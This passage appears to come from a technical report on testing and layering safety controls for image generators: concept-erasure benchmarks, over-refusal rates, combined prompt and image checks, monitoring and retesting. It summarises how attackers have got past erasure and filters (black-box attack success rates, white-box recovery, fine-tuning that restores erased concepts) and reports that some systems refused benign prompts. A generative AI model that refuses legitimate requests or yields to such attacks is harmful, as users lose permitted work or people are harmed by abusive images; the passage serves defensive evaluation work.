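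Fuchi and Takagi's benchmark, EraseEval, has a better way of combining scores: it multiplies four scores between 0 and 1 and takes the fourth root, so one bad score lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.7 but combine to 0.52. One of the four scores measures how well the model draws the rest of a prompt that names the erased concept. After a developer erases Elon Musk, for example, a request for his photograph should ideally produce a picture of someone else. Many of the 11 methods that Fuchi and Takagi tested did badly on this measure, although almost all of them preserved unrelated content.

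### Damage to similar concepts

The simplest way to find hidden losses is to test the concepts that erasure is most likely to damage. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), from Google, McGill University and Rice University, introduces EraseBench, which covers more than 100 concepts and four kinds of relation between erased and tested concepts. After erasing "cat", the researchers ask for tigers and cheetahs, which look similar. After erasing one painter, they ask for painters with a similar style. They also test members of the same family, such as guppies after goldfish, and concepts often paired with the erased one, such as the moon after the sun. Each concept has more than ten prompts, with ten images per prompt.

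*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark. Its 5,056 prompts describe 79 objects in 64 ways each by adding a size, a colour, a material or some combination of them. After erasing "car" from a model, researchers can use the prompts to check whether the model still generates a "small red car" and whether it can still generate a "red bus".

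Both teams used CLIP to decide whether each image contained the requested thing. The table shows the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that did. The EraseBench columns cover only objects that look alike.

| Method | EraseBench: erased | EraseBench: similar | Side Effect Evaluation: erased | Side Effect Evaluation: to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 30.0% | 66.9% |
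| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | – | – |
| RECE | – | – | 23.1% | 57.6% |

UCE preserved the most in both tests, but in EraseBench it left the object it was meant to erase in two out of five images. The losses were larger for painters. With Receler, CLIP recognised the style of similar painters in 22.8 percent of images, down from 69.0 percent.

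Removing a concept can lower the quality of images of other concepts, even when those images remain recognisable. Amara and colleagues scored images with a model trained on people's ratings of visible flaws, where 100 would be flawless. After the removal of "cat", UCE scored 72.4, slightly below MACE and AdvUnlearn and far below the original model's 87.7. UCE's tigers were still recognisable, but they were no better drawn than those from methods that produced fewer recognisable tigers. Eleven people from the researchers' own institution compared pairs of images of concepts that should have survived, and they preferred the original model's images for quality and lack of distortion.

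Saha and colleagues found that erasing a concept did the most damage to the permitted concepts closest to it, yet could leave specific examples of the erased concept intact. After UCE erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles, such as cars and buses, still produced a vehicle 94.2 percent of the time, compared with 95.7 percent before. They also measured attribute leakage, in which a description moves to the wrong object. For example, a model with benches erased may draw a wooden bird when the prompt asks for a wooden bench and a bird. Leakage occurred in 35 percent of images from the unedited model and 52 to 61 percent of images from the edited ones.

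*EMMA*, a benchmark of 206 concepts, gives a reason to treat such figures with caution. It covers objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and brand logos, and it asks for them by name, by synonym and through descriptions that never name them. To choose a judge for the objects, the researchers labelled images by hand and scored three classifiers by the overlap between their labels and the human ones:

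overlap = labels in both lists / labels in either list

If a picture shows a person, a handbag and a backpack, and the classifier reports those three plus a suitcase, the overlap is 3/4. CLIP's average overlap was 0.97 on the unedited model's images. It fell to 0.51 on images from models edited with MACE, UCE and ESD, and even the best classifier reached only 0.68 on those images.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the edited models also received the harder, indirect prompts. CLIP also had a harder task in *EMMA*, where it had to list everything in the picture, than in the other two benchmarks. Saha and colleagues repeated their main test with three question-answering models and got results within about three points of CLIP's. This supports the CLIP results, though all four models could share a weakness. The direction of the results in the table is probably right, but the exact losses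 are less certain.

*EMMA* also tests whether an edit changes who appears when a prompt doesn't specify gender or ethnicity, by comparing images for "person" with images for "woman" and "man". For example, after ESD erased "clock", the neutral images looked more like the images of men. But most changes in structural similarity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 were below 0.02 and went in both directions, so there is little evidence of a general effect.

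### Combining objects and attributes

A model can still draw bananas and dogs but fail to draw a green banana beside a brown dog. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of failure after nudity removal. They applied 16 removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of them at two settings, and used the T2I-CompBench++ benchmark to score colours, shapes, textures, positions, numbers and more complex scenes.

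They also had a language model rewrite 200 sexual prompts to remove the nudity, for instance changing "a naked man" to "a man", and measured how well the edited models drew these neutral versions. The table shows some of the results. "Nudity removed" is the share of the original 200 prompts that no longer produced nudity.

| Method | Nudity removed | Neutral versions | Combinations | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
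| None | 0% | 0.273 | 0.321 | 17.87 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.268 | 0.324 | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.233 | 0.321 | 18.34 |
| ResAlign, utility setting | 100% | 0.242 | 0.312 | 18.49 |
| ResAlign, safety setting | 100% | 0.160 | 0.303 | 18.66 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.248 | 0.287 | 17.96 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.097 | 0.203 | 18.48 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.020 | 0.052 | 73.11 |

AdvUnlearn and the utility setting of ResAlign have almost the same FID, but AdvUnlearn lost 37 percent of its compositional ability and ResAlign lost 3 percent. EraseDiff's collapse did show up in its FID, so the metric is still useful for detecting a completely broken model.

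Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removing nudity and preserving combinations. Their own figures are more encouraging for ACE, which removed nearly all the nudity and kept its combination score. But ACE lost 15 percent on the neutral versions, so it damaged content close to the erased concept, which a test about bananas and dogs would miss. The nudity test used ordinary prompts, and UCE's good balance looks less impressive because white-box attacks easily recovered the concepts it had erased.

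The size of the loss also depends on the benchmark. On GenEval, AdvUnlearn lost only 10 percent overall. UCE had improved slightly on T2I-CompBench++, but on GenEval it drew two requested objects correctly in 26.8 percent of images, down from 35.1 percent. Percentage losses in object placement mean little on GenEval because the original model placed objects correctly only 3.3 percent of the time.

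### Over-refusal

None of these benchmarks measures refusals. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first large benchmark to do so for image generators. It has 4,600 benign prompts that contain alarming words or themes, in nine categories such as privacy, violence and self-harm. One is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the game Minecraft.

A language model wrote the prompts by converting harmless questions from an existing collection or generating new requests. The same model then filtered out those it classified as harmful. Human reviewers checked a sample of the remaining prompts and found that more than 92 percent in every category were benign. Cheng and colleagues also tested most of the candidates on Chameleon, a model that often refuses requests, and kept the ones it frequently refused. They then rewrote 1,800 of the benign prompts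 as harmful ones, kept the 1,785 that passed the checks, and ran both sets on five systems.

| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, web version | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer version | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

A harmful prompt counts as handled safely if the system refuses it or if at least two of three vision-language models classify the image as harmless.

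All five systems date from 2023 or 2024, and OpenAI and Black Forest Labs have since released several newer ones, so the figures describe past products. The figures also don't estimate how often ordinary users were refused, because Cheng and colleagues chose prompts near the boundary. Even a much lower refusal rate would matter where violations are rare, as in the earlier base-rate example.

Across systems and categories, greater safety tended to come with more refusals of benign prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898. However, the developer version of DALL-E 3 refused fewer benign prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also handled more harmful ones safely, so greater safety doesn't always require more over-refusal. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 percent of the benign prompts but only 58.4 percent of the harmful ones, so something other than the harm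 must have triggered its refusals.

Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal by having a language model reword benign prompts. Imagen 3's refusal rate for benign prompts related to illegal activities fell from 48 to 2 percent, but only 44 percent of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. A user whose request changes that much still doesn't get the picture they wanted, so counting only refusals understates the harm to legitimate requests.

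Which refusals count as excessive depends on the policy. OVERT counts educational use of copyrighted work as acceptable, so a company with a stricter rule would score badly for enforcing it. But its prompt generator accepts new instructions. When Cheng and colleagues allowed only works by authors who had died, the generator produced requests involving *Hamlet* and Mozart instead of video games. A company can test its own exceptions the same way.

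### Why the damage spreads

Erasure damages permitted content mainly because related concepts share weights, so a change aimed at spaniels also affects other dogs. Bui and colleagues mapped these effects with 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 images of every other concept, and calculated:

effect of erasing e on c = share of images showing c before − share showing c after

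The results form a graph in which points are concepts and arrows show how erasing one concept affects another. Strong effects almost always stayed within a group. Erasing "English springer" made images of other dogs worse but hardly affected images of vehicles. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Two concepts the model had never drawn well, "bell cote" and "oboe", got worse whatever the researchers erased. Rare subjects may therefore need their own tests, even if they are unrelated to the policy.

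Erasing nudity had little effect on this graph. But none of the 25 concepts is a person, so the experiment couldn't detect damage to pictures of swimmers, patients or classical statues.

A badly chosen replacement adds to the damage. Many methods redirect the erased concept to an empty prompt or a general phrase such as "a photo", which forces a large change in the model's output. Bui and colleagues compared seven replacements in each group. A synonym caused the least damage but hardly erased the concept. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Of the replacements that erased the concept, a closely related one, such as "moving van" for "garbage truck", did the least damage.

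Erasing more concepts also does more damage to related concepts that should remain. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that after UCE erased a single dog breed, a classifier recognised the other breeds in 49 to 57 percent of images, compared with 10 percent after UCE erased ten breeds.

One way to reduce the damage to related concepts is to list them as concepts to preserve. Amara and colleagues tried this while erasing "cat", adding tigers, panthers and similar animals to the list. Images of tigers improved but remained worse than the original model's, and cats began to reappear as the list grew. This would be expected if cats and tigers share features, because protecting tigers would also partly protect cats.

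### Choosing a better replacement

Adaptive Guided Erasure, the method that Bui and colleagues based on their graph, looks for the close relative automatically. Drawing the full graph for every concept would take far too long, so the method uses changes in the model's predictions as a substitute. For an erased concept e, it scores each candidate replacement t:

score = |edited prediction for e − original prediction for t|² + λ × |edited prediction for t − original prediction for t|²

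The search picks the candidate with the highest score, and training then changes the weights to lower that score. The first term is small for synonyms, so the search tends to avoid them. The second term is large for concepts that the edit is already damaging, which the graph showed to be close relatives.

Suppose the erased concept is "garbage truck" and λ is 1. A synonym might score 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, "saxophone" 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85, and "moving van" 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the search picks "moving van". Training then makes garbage trucks look like moving vans and also repairs the damage to moving vans. With a low λ, "saxophone" would score highest because the first term would count for more. The method can also blend several concepts into one replacement.

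In the test with ten kinds of object, the method preserved the five that were not erased in 95.6 percent of images, close to the original model's 97.6 percent. The next best method preserved them in 79.9 percent and UCE in 49.5 percent. The method's erasure was slightly weaker. The erased objects were absent from the classifier's top five guesses in 95.7 percent of images, compared with 100 percent for UCE and 97.6 percent for MACE.

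Bui and colleagues' main experiments include no adversarial prompts, so any loss of robustness is unknown. There is some reason to expect a loss, because a replacement that shares many features with the erased concept leaves the model able to generate those features. An attacker might then need to recover only the features that differ.

### Protecting the neighbours directly

Shi and colleagues' method, NLCE, needs no training and works in three stages. It first collects words related to the erased concept, keeps the concrete and familiar ones, and ranks them by visual similarity. It then modifies the cross-attention matrices with this operation:

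new vector = old vector − β × (part along the erased concept) + γ × (the share of that part that also lies along the neighbours)

Suppose the erased breed points along (1, 0) and its only neighbour along (0.6, 0.8), with β = 1 and γ = 0.5. Subtraction alone would turn the neighbour's vector into (0, 0.8). The last term changes this to about (0.11, 0.94), which is closer to the original direction. But the same term also leaves the erased breed's vector at (0.18, 0.24) instead of zero, so part of the erased concept remains.

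NLCE's later stages find the regions of the picture that still respond to the erased concept, weaken the attention there, and set the internal features to zero where the response is strongest.

In tests of erasing two flowers and two dog breeds, the classifier recognised the remaining classes in 76 to 84 percent of images with NLCE, more than with any of the nine other methods. The range for RECE was 61 to 73 percent. However, RECE removed all four targets completely, whereas NLCE left the camellia in 12 percent of images and the Chesapeake Bay retriever in 16 percent.

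| Ten dog breeds erased at once | Erased breeds still recognised | Other breeds recognised | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 34.99 |
| MACE | 0.4% | 1.5% | 21.67 |
| RECE | 2.0% | 19.5% | 30.05 |
| AdaVD | 34.4% | 60.0% | 35.03 |
| NLCE | 26.8% | 91.9% | 34.94 |

AdaVD, another training-free method, lost two fifths of the other breeds, yet its CLIP score was higher than the original model's. This is another example of how little the CLIP score reveals.

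Shi and colleagues rank the methods by a harmonic mean of erasure and preservation, and NLCE scores highest by a wide margin. The mean gives equal weight to erasing the target concept and preserving neighbouring ones. This may be reasonable for dog breeds, but a company enforcing an absolute rule could not accept a control that fails on a quarter of plain requests. Raising β and lowering γ strengthens erasure but reduces image quality, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge for nudity. Their main experiments don't include an attack designed to defeat NLCE.

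### Plotting safety against quality

Almost every control has a setting, like β, that trades off safety against quality, so a single pair of scores describes only one point on a curve. To draw the curve, testers run the control at several strengths, from almost none to the strongest that still produces usable pictures. They measure the attack success rate and the four costs at each strength, using the same prompts, judges and number of tries. They have to rerun any attack that adapts to the model at each strength, because an input found against a weak setting is poor evidence of how well a strong one resists attack. They should also plot each cost separately, since an average of the four could hide the one that matters.

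Here are invented results for two controls:

| Strength | A: attacks that succeed | A: related prompts that work | B: attacks that succeed | B: related prompts that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 95% | 30% | 90% |
| Medium | 15% | 85% | 10% | 82% |
| Strong | 5% | 60% | 4% | 75% |

Someone promoting A could compare its medium setting with B's strong setting and report that A preserves more, 85 percent against 75. They could also compare A's medium setting with B's weak setting and report that A has half the attack success rate. Both claims are true, but a company that tolerates an attack success rate of at most 5 percent has to use the strong settings, where B is safer and preserves much more.

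The two ResAlign settings show the effect in real data. Both removed nudity from all 200 prompts, so the test can't show whether the safety setting resists attacks that the utility setting doesn't. It shows only the safety setting's losses, including 41 percent on the neutral versions, compared with 11 percent for the utility setting. Measuring the curve requires attacks strong enough to succeed sometimes.

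The judge's threshold can also change a ranking. When Bui and colleagues counted nudity detections with a confidence of at least 0.3, an earlier method called AP left nudity in 3.64 percent of images and their own method in 5.06 percent. At a threshold of 0.5, their method did better, leaving nudity in 1.53 percent of images compared with 1.70 percent for AP. Testers should therefore report results at several thresholds or choose one in advance by comparing the judge's detections with human labels.

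Results also depend on the starting noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) takes nudity prompts that look safe with a benchmark's fixed seed and reruns them with 20 other seeds. A developer who tunes a control on one seed may choose a strength that works only for that seed.

If a developer tries 20 strength settings and reports the best result, even an honest search will somewhat overstate that setting's performance, because part of its advantage is luck with those particular prompts. The developer should choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another, with different benign prompts and different attacks in each. For an absolute rule, the developer should consider only settings that stay within the highest failure rate the company will accept, and choose among those by quality.

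## Combining conditional and unconditional controls in a working system

A safety-quality curve describes a single control, but a working system needs several controls to enforce a whole policy. Its operator has to choose where to enforce each rule and then find out how the controls behave together.

### Matching rules to controls

Removing content from the weights suits an absolute rule, because no user will ever be entitled to it. A rule with exceptions needs a gate, or a guard that reads the policy, so that what is allowed can differ between users. The table applies this distinction to the five rules of the hypothetical hosted service from earlier.

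| Rule | In the weights | When the request arrives | On the finished image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No sexual image of anyone who is, or looks, under 18 | Erase nudity from the general model | Refuse | Block, for every user and every model |
| 2. No nude image of a real person | Same edit | Refuse sexual edits of uploaded photographs | Block, for every user and every model |
| 3. No nudity of invented adults, with exceptions | Same edit | Send permitted users to another model | Block, unless the account has an exception |
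| 4. No graphic injury, with exceptions | No change | Look up the customer's registration | A guard reads that customer's policy |
| 5. No real person in swimwear, except in some countries | No change | Look up the checked country | A guard reads that country's policy |

The company can serve the first three rules with one edit, which is to erase nudity from its general model. Rules 1 and 2 forbid combining nudity with children or real people, and it is impractical to remove children or real people from the model. Creţu and colleagues found that filtering out children damaged pictures of playgrounds and mothers, and an uploaded photograph can supply a face that the model never learned. Nudity can be erased because rule 3 already denies it to ordinary users.

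The edit still needs an image check as a backup, because every erasure method tested so far fails on some inputs. No account setting should be able to turn off this check for rules 1 and 2.

The company leaves rules 4 and 5 out of the model's weights, since a model that couldn't depict blood would be useless to a registered horror service. Instead, the system looks up the facts it can verify, selects the matching policy text, and gives the guard that text and the finished image. The prompt should not affect which text the system selects, since anyone can claim in a prompt to make horror films. The company also has to test the guard on each policy text, because guards often do poorly on policies they weren't trained on.

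### Restoring erased content for a permitted user

Suppose a medical school under contract asks the general model for an anatomical drawing of a nude adult. The gate approves the request based on the school's account, but the figure comes out clothed or distorted because the model's weights were edited to erase nudity. A gate can switch off a safeguard that is separate from the model, such as a filter, but not an erasure, since the same edited weights process every request.

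The company could run a second, unedited model for permitted accounts. A model the size of FLUX.2-dev needs 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a second copy would require a lot of extra hardware for what may be few customers.

A removable module takes fewer resources than a second full model. Receler's erasers are lightweight additions to the denoiser, which a service could leave out for a permitted request. TEA changes only the text encoder, so a service could keep one denoiser and two encoders and choose an encoder for each request.

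With a second model or a removable module, the erasure becomes a conditional control, because the identity check decides whether it applies. A stolen account or a routing error would give someone the unedited model. The company could reduce this risk by instead using a module that adds clinical anatomy to the edited model. It would have to test this module carefully, because training that restores medical nudity might also bring back sexual images.

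### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a weight edit fails on 10 percent of adversarial prompts, and an image check misses 10 percent of prohibited images. If the two failures are independent, both layers fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percent of the prompts. If the check misses exactly the images that the edit lets through, it adds nothing and the failure rate stays at 10 percent. In general:

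both fail = share the first layer misses × share of those that the second layer also misses

The image check's miss rate can be much higher than usual on images that get past the edit. If the edit fails on 10 percent of the prompts and the image check misses 40 percent of the resulting images, the system fails on 4 percent of the prompts.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) contains a rare measurement of this overlap. OpenAI generated images from prompts written to violate its policy, used an automated grader to identify the prohibited ones, and recorded whether the prompt check and the image check would each have caught them. It tested both the standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before it generates an image. The last row of the table is the product of the two miss rates.

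| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited images | 685 | 464 |
| Missed by the image check | 87 | 107 |
| Missed by the prompt check | 156 | 242 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Expected if independent | 20 | 56 |

In thinking mode, the two checks failed almost independently. In standard mode, both missed the same image about a third more often than they would have if their failures were independent, although a gap of that size is at the edge of what chance could produce.

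Both checks did worse in thinking mode, probably because safety training had already dealt with the easier cases. OpenAI trained the model in this mode to turn prohibited requests into permitted ones, and 6.7 percent of its images violated the policy, compared with 22 percent in standard mode. The checks then caught 87.5 percent of the violating images, compared with 96.1 percent in standard mode. In each mode, slightly under 0.9 percent of all generated images were prohibited and passed both checks. Adding up the separately measured benefits of safety training and filters would therefore have overstated their combined effect.

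These figures may also understate the overlap, because any kind of prohibited image that both the grader and the image check miss isn't counted as prohibited.

### Why failures coincide

Layers that share a weakness can fail together. If a prompt check and a denoising control both use the same CLIP embedding, a prompt that CLIP represents in an unusual way may get past both. But if the prompt check used a separate encoder, it could again interpret a prompt differently from the generator. A reasonable compromise is to base the prompt check on the generator's embedding and add an image check that receives only the generated image.

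A shared training set or classifier can have the same effect. Suppose a company uses NudeNet to decide which images to delete from its training data, and uses it again to check generated images. If NudeNet doesn't recognise nudity in a certain style of drawing, those drawings stay in the training data, the model learns to imitate them, and the image check misses the results.

OpenAI uses the same safety model on the inputs and the finished picture in ChatGPT Images 2.5, so a weakness in that model could affect both checks. A separate language model checks each request first, which reduces the risk.

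Attackers can make failures coincide too. An attacker who keeps trying discards every prompt that any layer blocks and is left with those that pass them all. A company should therefore measure joint failures with testers who know about every layer. It should also run every layer on every test prompt, including those another layer has blocked, because otherwise it can't tell how much the layers' failures overlap.

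### The average cost of each kind of control

Suppose an always-on control lowers the quality of every benign image by 2 percent. A gated control lowers quality by 20 percent, but only on the 1 percent of benign requests that its gate wrongly flags:

always-on: 100% × 2% = 2% average loss

gated: 1% × 20% = 0.2% average loss

The gated control wrongly flags 1 percent of benign requests. Even if it refused all of them, a complete loss to those users, the average loss across benign requests would be 1 percent. The always-on control's average loss is ten times as large, at 10 percent. The gated control's average loss would therefore stay lower until its gate wrongly flagged 10 percent of benign requests.

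The average false-alarm rate doesn't show which requests are affected. Suppose the gate wrongly flags 1 percent of benign requests, and all of the flagged requests are medical or historical. If medical and historical requests make up 2 percent of benign traffic, the gate wrongly flags half of them. An always-on edit can be just as uneven, because erasing nudity degrades pictures of swimmers far more than pictures of kayaks.

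An always-on control has no gate for an attacker to fool, which justifies a 2 percent loss for rule 1. It would be a poor choice for rule 4 because it would make every user's landscapes and birthday cards slightly worse and take gore away from the customers who are allowed to have it.

Adding gates also adds false alarms. Two gates that each flag 1 percent of benign requests will together flag nearly 2 percent if their mistakes are independent, but only 1 percent if their mistakes coincide. Gates with independent mistakes catch more violations together but also flag more legitimate requests, so each extra gate needs to catch enough additional violations to justify the false alarms it adds.

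### What developers say they layer

OpenAI describes the most layers. It filters its training data, checks requests and images, and analyses uploaded images together with the prompt to spot malicious edits. It also runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors. For biological misuse, automated systems and human reviewers also examine conversations afterwards, and OpenAI suspends some accounts. Generated images carry metadata about their origin and an invisible watermark. These may help to trace a prohibited image but can't prevent one.

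Google DeepMind reports in its model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, that it developed the model, which Google sells as Nano Banana 2, with internal safety teams and used evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) to improve it and inform decisions. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) describe Google's and OpenAI's hosted services as having the same basic layers: a prompt classifier, moderation of finished images, and a generator trained to avoid prohibited content.

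Before each of its five open-weight FLUX.2 releases, Black Forest Labs (2026) filtered its data, fine-tuned its models and commissioned outside tests. It also sends takedown requests to sites and businesses that misuse its models, may ban users who break its policies, and runs an email hotline for feedback. Black Forest Labs says people must share their contact details and accept the licence to download FLUX.2-dev, a limited form of access control that applies only once.

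You can't tell from a list of layers how often they fail together. In autumn 2026 White Circle, the security company where Kharlapenko works, reported that black-box attacks obtained prohibited nudity on 3.3 percent of prompts from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 9.5 percent from Nano Banana 2, according to Kharlapenko and colleagues. For the later GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and Nano Banana 2.1, it reported 7.8 and 20.7 percent, according to EURweb.

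White Circle counted a prompt as successful if at least one of three images violated the rule, so these rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's. On OpenAI's fixed set of prompts, prohibited images reached the user 1.64 percent of the time with Images 2.0 and 1.41 percent with Flare, a difference that was not statistically significant. The newer model was therefore about as safe as the older one by OpenAI's test, but White Circle found the newer model easier to attack. Both results could be right, because a fixed set of prompts can miss weaknesses that appear only when someone looks for new ones.

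The cause of the increase is unknown. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, White Circle suspects that more capable models are better at following unusual instructions, or that developers prioritized capability over safeguards. White Circle also wants mandatory testing by independent bodies. It works in AI security and could benefit from such a rule, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the measurements.

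### Hosted services and released weights

Anyone with the released weights can leave out the filters, and Liu and Zhang found that light fine-tuning can often restore concepts that erasure had suppressed. The remaining controls are then up to whoever deploys the model. On its page for a small FLUX.2 model, *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, NVIDIA tells users to add content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls, and to review them regularly.

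Many deployers check neither prompts nor outputs. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports a study by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, of apps on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. These small apps, called Spaces, let people run a model in a web browser. In June 2026, AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and used a language model to examine the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 percent of these showed any check on outputs, and none checked the prompt or uploaded images.

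A missing filter would matter less if the models themselves refused harmful requests. AI Forensics gave the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces the same plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied. The test was small, with a single request, but that request wasn't adversarial, so there is little point in asking how well those seven models would withstand an attack.

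AI Forensics also set up image-editing Spaces of its own that recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week, these Spaces received 1,081 different submissions. A vision-language model classified 73 percent as sexual, and 83 percent of those were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7 percent targeted a minor.

It is doubtful that 73 percent is a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual use. Users who received an error may have reworded their prompts and tried again, and each new wording would have counted as another submission.

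Even if the true share is much lower, these figures change the argument about over-refusal. In the earlier base-rate example, violations were so rare that most blocked requests were legitimate. On Spaces like these, about 61 percent of requests (0.73 × 0.83) were to undress or sexualise someone. If all of those broke the rules, the same detector would block about 576 violations and 4 other requests out of every 1,000 requests.

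The host is in a good position to act because it runs the apps, even though other people write them. An August 2026 update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce intimate images. Testing each app takes much less work than checking every picture, but the host would have to repeat the test whenever an app's creator changed the model.

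Removing a released model from one site has a limited effect. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another such site.

Hosted apps aren't automatically safer either, because operators can add controls but may not do so. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores and found that 109 could produce nude images of people without their consent, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). Such apps may also be illegal in the European Union from December 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the coming ban as covering both systems designed to make intimate imagery and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against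 it.

### Monitoring

After launch, the operator no longer has a labelled set of violations, and reviewing random images helps little when violations are rare. In the base-rate example, 50 violations out of a million requests got past the detector, so a random sample of 1,000 passed images would have about a 5 percent chance of containing one or more. Reviewers will find more by looking at images that one check flagged and another passed.

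Two different checks also allow an estimate of how many violations both missed:

estimated violations = caught by the first × caught by the second / caught by both

In OpenAI's standard-mode test, the image check caught 598 prohibited images and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658 different images, including 469 that both checks caught. Assuming the checks fail independently, the formula estimates about 675 violations in total (598 × 529 / 469), which would leave 17 missed. The checks actually missed 27. The formula underestimates the number missed when the checks tend to miss the same images.

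On a live service, both checks have to process the same images, so the method works for two image checks but not when a prompt check has already refused the request. People also have to confirm the flagged images, or false alarms will distort the estimate.

Each route to the generator needs its own monitoring, as the differences between Grok's interfaces suggested. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's Images 2.0 and Recraft v4 refused to draw identity documents for minors in their consumer apps but produced them through their developer interfaces. The source is a press release from a company that sells AI detection.

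### Appeals

Appeals can reveal some of the over-refusal that monitoring for violations misses. In *Nano Banana is unusable because of the new safety filters*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that the system blocked a harmless prompt and returned only the code "IMAGE_OTHER". One complaint doesn't establish how often this happens, but it illustrates why a user who gets no reason can't tell whether to reword the request, verify their identity or appeal.

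A service can name the rule it applied without revealing which word or score triggered the refusal, since those details would help attackers. If it altered the prompt or the image instead of refusing, it should tell the user.

A reviewer should be able to overturn a block under an absolute rule only if the system misjudged the facts, for example by mistaking a statue for a real person. For rule 3, an identity check may be the right response to an appeal. Prompts from successful appeals are also useful as benign examples in future tests of over-refusal, but a person should approve each one first because attackers can appeal too.

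### Retesting after a change

Changing the model, text encoder, sampler, threshold or policy text can invalidate earlier test results, so the whole system needs to go through the same test procedure again after each change. Friedrich and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless pictures can make a model less safe.

After a repair, testers should try new variations of the prompt that first exposed the problem, as well as the prompt itself. The security company Mindgard describes getting sexualised and violent images from ChatGPT in MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report from June 2026. OpenAI added safeguards against that type of prompt, but Mindgard reported that slightly different prompts still worked.

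To compare an old system with a new one, testers can run both on the same prompts and look only at those where the results differ. Suppose 12 prompts fail only on the old system and 5 fail only on the new one. If the systems were equally safe, each of these 17 prompts would be as likely to fail on one as on the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 14 percent of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck. OpenAI used this method, called McNemar's test, to compare Images 2.5 with Images 2.0. Testers should also run fresh attacks on the new system.

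A company can forbid new content more easily than it can permit content it has already erased from the model's weights. It can add a new rule to the prompt check and the guard's policy text the same day, test them, and decide later whether to erase the content from the weights. Permitting erased content requires the earlier weights, because changing the text doesn't affect what the model can draw. The company should therefore keep a secure copy of those weights and test the restored model against every rule that still applies.
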